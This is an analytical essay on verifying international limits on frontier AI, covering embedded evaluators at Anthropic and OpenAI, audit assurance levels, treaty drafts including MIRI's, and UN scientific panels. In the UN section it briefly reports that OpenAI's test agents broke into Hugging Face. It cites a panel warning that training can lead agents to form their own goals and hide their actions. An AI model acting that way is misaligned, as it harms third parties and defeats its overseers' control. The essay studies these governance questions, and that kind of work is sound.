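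Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can remove material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs. METR may comment publicly on whether the cuts are justified. Сизов (2026) describes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Under the previous, stricter terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed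 that review, but it cut nothing.

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, a wider right than the October categories gave. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

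The arrangement did let METR disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could see that METR disagreed, but had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

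A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text of METR's report on Anthropic. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and conceded that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold a document from the public but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had also declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

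OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it would seriously hamper an inspection that relied on interviews.

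Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in more detail than most. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish which requests OpenAI declined, but it is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz compared the pilot unfavourably with Altman's promise.

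The table sets these rights beside those of an IAEA inspector.

| | IAEA inspector | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | A treaty and an agreement with the state | The company's offer | A six-week agreement |
| What the team may see | Nuclear material and records; other places under the Additional Protocol | Roughly what the company's own risk teams use | Selected models, tests and records |
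| Publication | Details stay confidential | METR publishes; the company cannot veto | Transluce publishes, except on internal-only models |
| Redaction | The state cannot edit the agency's findings | Set categories; any non-public information in the November assessment | OpenAI may request cuts to non-public information |
| Who can receive the full findings | The Board of Governors | No outside authority by right | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
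| If the host refuses | The Board can go to the Security Council | METR can criticise the cuts publicly | Transluce can report the refusal |

In some ways the evaluators have more freedom than inspectors do. An IAEA inspector cannot publish findings, and few inspectors of any kind get a desk and a laptop among the people they are checking. But the IAEA can take its findings to a board that the inspected state does not control. Transluce's full report goes to a committee on OpenAI's side, and the British committee had no copy of METR's. An international agreement would benefit more from having a body with authority read the findings in confidence than from giving evaluators a right to publish.

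These arrangements resemble the voluntary first step that OpenAI proposed in May 2023, and the companies took more than three years to get this far. The work now has outside examiners and dates, but the companies still set the terms and can withdraw them. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits will not depend on the companies' goodwill, but a state law cannot bind a foreign government's laboratory.

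### How much an audit can prove

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, and his colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing such arrangements. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At levels 2 and 3, they get more access and take less on trust. At level 4, auditing is continuous, and its findings should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and his colleagues consider this the level a treaty would need.

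They recommend level 1 as a general starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judge that level 4 is not yet feasible because auditors lack reliable ways to detect deliberate deception. For instance, an auditor would have to know that a company had not kept a second set of records or hidden a training run.

METR's access at Anthropic is unusually wide, but it does not solve this problem. The evaluators use laptops issued by the company and systems that it runs, so a dishonest company could control much of what they see. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, has too few people, in Gyges's view, and holds only powers that Anthropic can take back. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in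 large banks. The criticism is strongest against this comparison, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. However, Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and Anthropic's loss of its veto answers part of the complaint.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could prove true or false, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Better access will not solve these more basic problems, though they matter less for a treaty that limits chips or training compute. Hugging Face's policy chief, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), similarly wants expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

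### Would a rival let inspectors in?

Rival powers have admitted each other's inspectors before, so China and the United States might too, although many people assume they never would. For decades the Soviet Union treated inspection as a cover for spying, but in 1987 it accepted some of the most intrusive visits in the history of arms control. Under that year's treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, where for 13 years they checked what came out of the gate. Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a privately owned plant in Utah.

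In the same negotiations, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then withdrew the idea once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it, because American intelligence agencies and weapons makers did not want Soviet inspectors at their sites. Access can also end after it has been granted, as it did under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

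The missile inspectors also had less to steal. Both countries already knew how to build missiles, whereas a developer that is behind in AI could use a stolen training method within weeks. The leading country, currently the United States, would therefore risk more by opening its data centres.

The objection that inspections would expose secrets is convincing for inspectors who read code, but much weaker for those who count chips and read meters. China and the United States already admit OPCW inspectors to commercial chemical plants, and a visit to count chips need not reveal more than those visits do. Inspecting anything more would depend on sealed devices and shared computer rooms, which nobody has yet tried between rivals. Evaluators do now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of them answers to a rival government.

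## Treaty texts drafted since late 2023

Inspectors need a legal right to enter a data centre, which a treaty could give them. In the summer of 2023 governments were negotiating a convention on AI, but it dealt with human rights and did not provide for inspections of AI developers. Researchers and campaigners later wrote treaty texts that would limit AI development, but no governments have negotiated over any of them.

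### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In July 2023 its negotiators were working from the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under this draft, each state would have to make sure that AI systems respected human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state would have to require risk assessments, give people records they could use to contest decisions made with AI, and tell them when they were dealing with a machine. It would also need a procedure for suspending or banning uses of AI incompatible with human rights.

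None of these duties concerns a model's size or ability. Article 4 excludes research and development unless someone tests or uses a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, so most training runs would fall outside the convention. Each state would appoint its own independent bodies to supervise compliance, and a conference of the parties would exchange information and discuss problems. The draft also allowed exceptions to its principles under national law, including for defence and national security.

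National supervision suits a human rights treaty, because people harmed by their government's use of AI can usually complain to a court in their own country. It gives a state little information about the AI systems a rival is training.

Governments began signing the finished convention on 5 September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications,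 including three from members.

Parties also have some choice in how they deal with private companies, which build most frontier models. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to these companies, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

Even a convention with no inspections and no limits on AI development had not taken effect two years after it opened for signature. A treaty that requires far more of states is unlikely to take effect any sooner unless something frightens their governments.

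### A cap on computing

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, one of the first complete treaty texts to limit computing power. Miotti had co-written the MAGIC proposal a month earlier. The treaty's 13 articles ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, require regulation of those above 10^21, and ban human-level AI regardless of how much computing power it uses.

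The ban covers possession and use as well as development, and it makes no exception for existing models. According to a later estimate, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. States would therefore have had to withdraw a product already on sale, which would have made the treaty much harder to accept than a ban on new training runs.

The text leaves verification mostly to later negotiations. Parties would report how much advanced hardware they had and where it was. They would recognise the need for independent evaluators to investigate within their borders, and promise to negotiate in good faith over the rules and an agency to enforce them. The treaty sets no penalty, and a state that suspected dangerous development would report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

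Some of its smaller provisions would be useful in any agreement. Each state would have to rehearse stopping a training run and cutting off public access to a dangerous model. The parties would meet in Geneva every year to review the limit.

The final clauses are weak. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without restricting any country that has one. A party could leave on six months' notice and keep all its chips. It could build data centres while a member and start a forbidden training run on the day its membership ended.

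### Two plans that are not treaties

*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for about 20 years through licences, national bans and new international institutions. Its ban on training starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold for the ban in Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop large training runs. They compare it to taxation, where a tax code sets the rates, employers deduct tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for people who have paid too little. Governments would similarly set a compute limit. Licences and caps built into chips would prevent most violations, and audits would find others. Authorities could then impose fines or seize chips.

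Al Ramiah and colleagues' most useful idea for a treaty is that an expert panel could adjust the limit when a new model matched the best earlier ones on a broad set of tests with less computing. Miotti and Wasil provided for yearly reviews but gave no method for choosing the new limit. The panel would still need good tests, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a large safety margin until the science improves. They do not assume that the technology or the political will exists yet.

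### MIRI's two drafts

The most detailed texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause a catastrophe, and they want to delay its development, possibly for decades.

An early version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would set up an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Each party would have one vote in a general conference, and a council of 15 would oversee the agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats and elected countries the other ten. A majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspicious site, even in the United States or China.

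*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China instead of an agency. The two countries are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which can admit others. The council decides by consensus, so either country can block any decision. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because no agreement could work without both countries, and because a small council can change the rules quickly.

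Articles I to III set out the ban and the institutions. The parties promise not to develop superintelligence, which the text defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so Article II treats any unauthorised work above the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore only have to prove that someone had exceeded a limit. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day. Its head could tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Council members would fund the budget.

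Article IV of the agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give the technical body all the code and data beforehand. At least one American and one Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and either side could refuse. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could not take away any data, but they would see training code, which is among the easiest secrets to steal. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

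Article V would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had confirmed they had been destroyed.

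Article V would give the parties 120 days to find and collect everything. This is very ambitious because researchers have located only a small share of the world's frontier AI chips. Governments would presumably do much better, since they can demand sales records and researchers cannot. But an appendix to the agreement sets a slower timetable, in which authorities would not register clusters of around 16 chips until the second year. Many governments would therefore be in breach of Article V when the 120 days ended, even if they were doing their best.

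Under Articles VI and VII, which cover production and use, chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips. The agreement would normally forbid sales to countries outside it. In monitored data centres, the technical body could use inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeated computations to check what the chips were doing. If it could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might think this unfair.

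People could keep using models trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues accepted this partly because models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption now looks doubtful, given METR's concerns about Anthropic's July 2026 models. If existing models can do this work, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting training.

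Under Articles VIII and IX, the parties would ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps people train models outside monitored sites. The ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Each country would need an agency to warn researchers about the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers.

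One precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. A less coercive precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work from 1994. An AI agreement would also put many specialists out of work.

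Under Article X, the United States and China would each verify the agreement with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it learned. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and companies could not enforce secrecy contracts against them. Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. The chemical weapons treaty allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach the training limit, even with a fast 8-bit number format, so 24 hours might be quick enough if someone had noticed the site.

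However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus. If China suspected a site in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by voting no, and China could do the same for a site in Inner Mongolia. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The book's draft treaty also avoided it. The November text is therefore weaker than its predecessor in this respect, and weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that could most easily cheat.

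Articles XI and XII cover violations. An accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and they could target countries that never joined the treaty.

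A finding against the United States or China would again need the accused country's vote, but a party can take a Protective Action without the council's permission. It must have credible evidence, normally try sanctions and the Security Council first, and publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not annex or permanently occupy territory, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Between the two leading powers, the agreement would therefore ultimately depend on each side's intelligence and willingness to use force.

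**Articles XIII to XV** cover revision and withdrawal. The technical body could test new models to see whether the limits needed changing. The council could amend the agreement for all parties, which would meet every three years to review it. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would remain open to attack if it worked on superintelligence after leaving.

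This closes the loophole in Miotti and Wasil's treaty on paper, but it may be hard to enforce. A government that left to build superintelligence would have a strong motive to keep its chips. Sanctions might not stop it, since they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they did not adopt, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

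### Staged entry, costs and political will

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. They start tracking chips and pay for research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other each year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs.
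3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. They bring the full agreement into force with other countries.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on its effects on society.
6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened, because they would produce the chip counts and trials that verification lacks. But a government that expected to cheat would have more time to hide chips with each stage.

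Scher and colleagues list substantial drawbacks to their proposal. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Readers who think the danger is much smaller or much further off have little reason to accept them.

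They also state that the political will does not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when the agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. In its *Summary*, published that May, MIRI counters that support for a policy often seems impossible until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or near miss.

The existing text becomes less effective the longer governments wait to adopt it. Scher and colleagues thought it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it in 2025. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a training run at the text's limit of 10^24 FLOP a year later can do what took 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. That is more computing than DeepSeek used for R1, one of the strongest openly available models of early 2025.

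### The texts compared

| | Council of Europe working draft, July 2023 | Miotti and Wasil, November 2023 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | No AI outright; states need procedures for banning harmful uses | Developing, possessing or using AI above a compute limit; human-level AI | Training above a compute limit; some AI research; large chip clusters outside monitored sites |
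| Who verifies | Each state's own bodies | States report their hardware; an agency to follow | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and intelligence services |
| After a violation | Remedies in national law; negotiation or possibly a court for disputes between states | Reports to the Security Council; negotiation | More monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions; cyber or military action as a last resort |
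| How a state leaves | About three months' notice | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and the loss of its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| How the limits change | No limits; every party must accept an amendment | Yearly conference, later an agency | The technical body proposes and either council member can veto; emergency changes last 30 days |

Verification and penalties become much more demanding from left to right, and so does withdrawal. States negotiated only the text in the left-hand column.

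### Objections

Critics can fairly say that MIRI's agreement would give governments too much power, since officials would track researchers, approve training runs and control where people kept their chips. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement a company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and openness. Their reply depends on superintelligence being fairly close, because otherwise people would be under surveillance long before they benefited from it, and they might never benefit.

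They have less to offer the other countries in the coalition. An Indian or French government would hand over information about its chips, let foreign officials interview its researchers, and accept amendments it could recommend but not vote on. The council may invite such countries to its discussions or admit them as members, but it doesn't have to do either. A council elected partly by all parties, as in the book's draft, would be easier for these countries to accept, though it might also be slower.

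None of the 15 articles states what would end the ban. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a research field with years of success at making AI do what people intend and a closely monitored international project to develop AI further. They leave the details open because nobody yet knows how hard that kind of control is to achieve. A fixed date would be a mistake for the same reason. But since lifting the ban takes consensus, either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely, perhaps because the other would benefit more from ending it. The first review conference could at least try to agree on the tests that researchers would have to pass.

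An agreement also has to deal with states that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if the United States and China both stopped. They expect most countries to join because only members could buy the chips and because the two strongest powers would put pressure on them. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a special case because China claims it as its territory. Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites through an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar, although China would help to run the new arrangement and has no role in the existing one.

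Force is a poor way to deal with a country determined to stay out of the agreement. The parties promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action, but a country outside the agreement has not made that promise. If Russia stayed out, a strike on a Russian data centre could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

Lawyers would have a good deal to correct. The book's draft describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law", and both MIRI texts attribute the IAEA's Board of Governors to the NPT, which has no such board. That error is harmless, but Article XII has a more basic problem. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which speaks of cases where "an armed attack occurs". Whether a state may strike earlier, against a threat that is still developing, has long been disputed, and a training run is an even less obvious case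 than a missile about to launch. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. MIRI presents the text as an example for specialists to revise, so these faults do not discredit the whole design, but governments could not sign it as it stands.

### What the drafts still lack

No state has negotiated over any text that limits AI development, so nobody knows which provisions the United States or China would reject first. MIRI's agreement leaves many of its hardest details to annexes that do not exist yet, including what counts as an AI chip, which factories to monitor and how, and how to supervise a permitted training run. None of its articles specifies how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect.

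Nor does any draft have a costed inspectorate. The number of staff would depend mainly on how many sites there were and how closely inspectors watched them. American nuclear power stations each have two resident inspectors. At that rate, 1,000 data centres would need 2,000. If an American and a Chinese inspector had to be on duty at every site around the clock, with each person working 40 hours a week, the total would be

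1,000 sites × 2 inspectors × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 8,400 people

That is 30 times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. Moving the chips into 100 larger sites would cut the requirement to 840, but someone would have to pay for the buildings, the power supply and the move.

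## What governments have set up, and the renewed calls of 2026

Since 2023, governments have set up scientific panels and a network of institutes that test AI models, and have held several rounds of talks. No government has yet hired inspectors to check compliance with a limit on AI development. The IPCC, CERN and the IAEA have each served as a model, but only the bodies based on the IPCC are well advanced.

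### Two panels like the IPCC

At the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a report on what researchers knew about the risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio led the report, which came out in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. According to the November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio's advisers include representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, who give only technical feedback and don't endorse any policy.

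The UN wanted a scientific panel on AI that belonged to all its members. Its advisory body on AI had found that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. In a resolution on 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the panel and a regular conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue receives the panel's annual reports, according to the United Nations Information Center in Washington.

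The panel has 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China. The Secretary-General drew up the list of members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its preliminary report that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. It found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. It counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to company promises, and found that people rarely measure whether these work. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

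The panel can also publish short briefs, which lets it respond much faster than the IPCC. Its first brief came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel thought the obvious lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing.

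Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The disagreement matters for verification because auditors could look for carelessness with fairly ordinary security checks, but would need tests that do not yet exist if the training itself produces agents that deceive people. The panel's account leaves room for both explanations.

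The panel's mandate is narrow. Its reports have to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it does not tell governments which limit to adopt. The resolution also excludes military AI. This exclusion probably helped the resolution pass, but it leaves out the uses that rival states would most want to check.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden have questioned the panel's independence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the panel, but its preliminary report leaves out the amounts, the conditions and any declarations of members' interests. The researchers want full disclosure and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, though they do not regard the funding or the omissions as evidence of undue influence. Dignum had served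 on the advisory body that recommended the panel.

The July article's second criticism is more relevant to an inspectorate. The panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet many of the panel's statements about what AI can do rely on evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel has no power to demand better evidence, a problem that Suleyman and Schmidt foresaw in 2023.

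Governments could still use the panel to prepare for verification, since it has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments could ask it how much computing a dangerous model needs and how quickly that amount is falling. An advisory group gave the IAEA its provisional figure for plutonium in much the same way. The answer would need frequent revision, but a body that reports every year is better suited to that than a treaty conference.

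### Europe's version of CERN

European researchers were asking for a "CERN for AI" well before 2023. CLAIRE, founded in 2018 as a network of AI laboratories, wanted a central site where scientists from many countries could work together. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, also used the comparison, promising a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does.

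The European Commission began a pilot called RAISE in November 2025 with €107 million. It links researchers in existing institutions and has no laboratory of its own. At roughly €30,000 a chip, the whole sum would buy about 3,600 H100s and leave nothing for salaries or electricity. Those chips would take more than two years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The budget suits RAISE's purpose, which is to help scientists use AI in their work, but it could not support a laboratory that competed with the leading companies.

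The Commission's plan for "AI gigafactories" is much larger. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for several sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and also compared this plan to CERN. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so Europe would have the hardware to train a frontier model. But companies and researchers would use the sites for their own projects, whereas CERN's member states agree on one programme of experiments and all pay for it. European governments have not agreed to build a frontier model together or decided who would control its weights.

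A joint European laboratory would not restrain anyone else, because the plan does not include Hogarth's ban on work outside the laboratory. It might also add another competitor. The gigafactories could still help verification in a way their planners probably did not intend. Their locations will be public, and their operators will depend on public money. The EU could make a site's funding conditional on hosting trials of power meters, network taps and inspectors' visits, which would give researchers the test site they have lacked since 2023.

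### Why there is no agency

Guterres set up his advisory body in October 2023, four months after he endorsed the idea of an agency. Its 39 members published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They considered an international agency for AI but did not recommend one at that stage. They wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

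In 2024 the members were more concerned that so many countries had no part in the discussion and that existing efforts overlapped. They recommended seven lighter measures: the panel, the dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. That same month, world leaders backed the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which appears in the timeline in UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

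*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the advisory body with moving the debate from principles to the design of institutions. At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres announced a fund, a training network, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. None of these measures limits frontier AI, so they give an inspectorate nothing to enforce. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*.

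The advisory body's condition for an agency is reasonable in principle, because governments should not build an inspectorate for a danger that may never appear. But the body did not say how to judge when the risks have become serious enough. The scientific panel has since found that only a handful of organisations have trained frontier models, so the risks already look fairly concentrated. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late. An agency takes years to recruit and train inspectors, so it would have to start before the evidence was complete.

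Assessment came first because it is much easier. A panel can read published research, so no company has to let it into a data centre. The General Assembly can create a panel by a vote, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Countries can ignore a panel's reports, so nobody has to verify compliance. Hassabis had suggested the same order in October 2023.

The climate precedent gives little reason to expect the rest to follow quickly. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments signed a convention requiring them to report their emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, experts review those reports, but a country that misses its target still faces no penalty.

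### Institutes that test models

Several governments now employ people who could train an inspectorate. Britain set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States soon did the same. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The members have run joint exercises in which teams in different countries test the same model and compare their results.

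An international inspectorate would need this skill, because governments will not accept a finding that changes from one laboratory to another. But the institutes examine models and have no right to enter a data centre in another country. They cannot always examine models at home either; Anthropic refused to submit its latest model to the British institute. The scientific panel lists the network among international venues it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

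Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both governments wanted the institutes to pay more attention to national security. That focus may make them more influential at home, but it would also make it harder for China to accept them as neutral examiners. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to test each other's models, they would probably need a joint team or a third party.

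### The diplomacy of September

On 7 September 2026, Stanciuc reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked the countries where companies develop AI to agree on things it must never do (*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 16 September, Guterres urged competitors to cooperate and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). He spoke about AI again on 22 September, in his last address to the General Assembly (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026).

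The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gives the most complete account of that week. On 21 September Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

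Nobody can verify a promise to keep AI under human control until governments decide what would count as breaking it. The panel's definition is a start, but an inspector would still need a test of whether people can reliably stop a particular system.

Aguirre welcomed the speeches and then asked every country to require licences, hold companies and their executives liable, halt the most dangerous work, and ban sales by companies that break the rules. Governments could do all of this without a treaty. The sales ban resembles the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. But it would affect only foreign developers that want to sell in the country imposing it, so it would not reach a secret military project.

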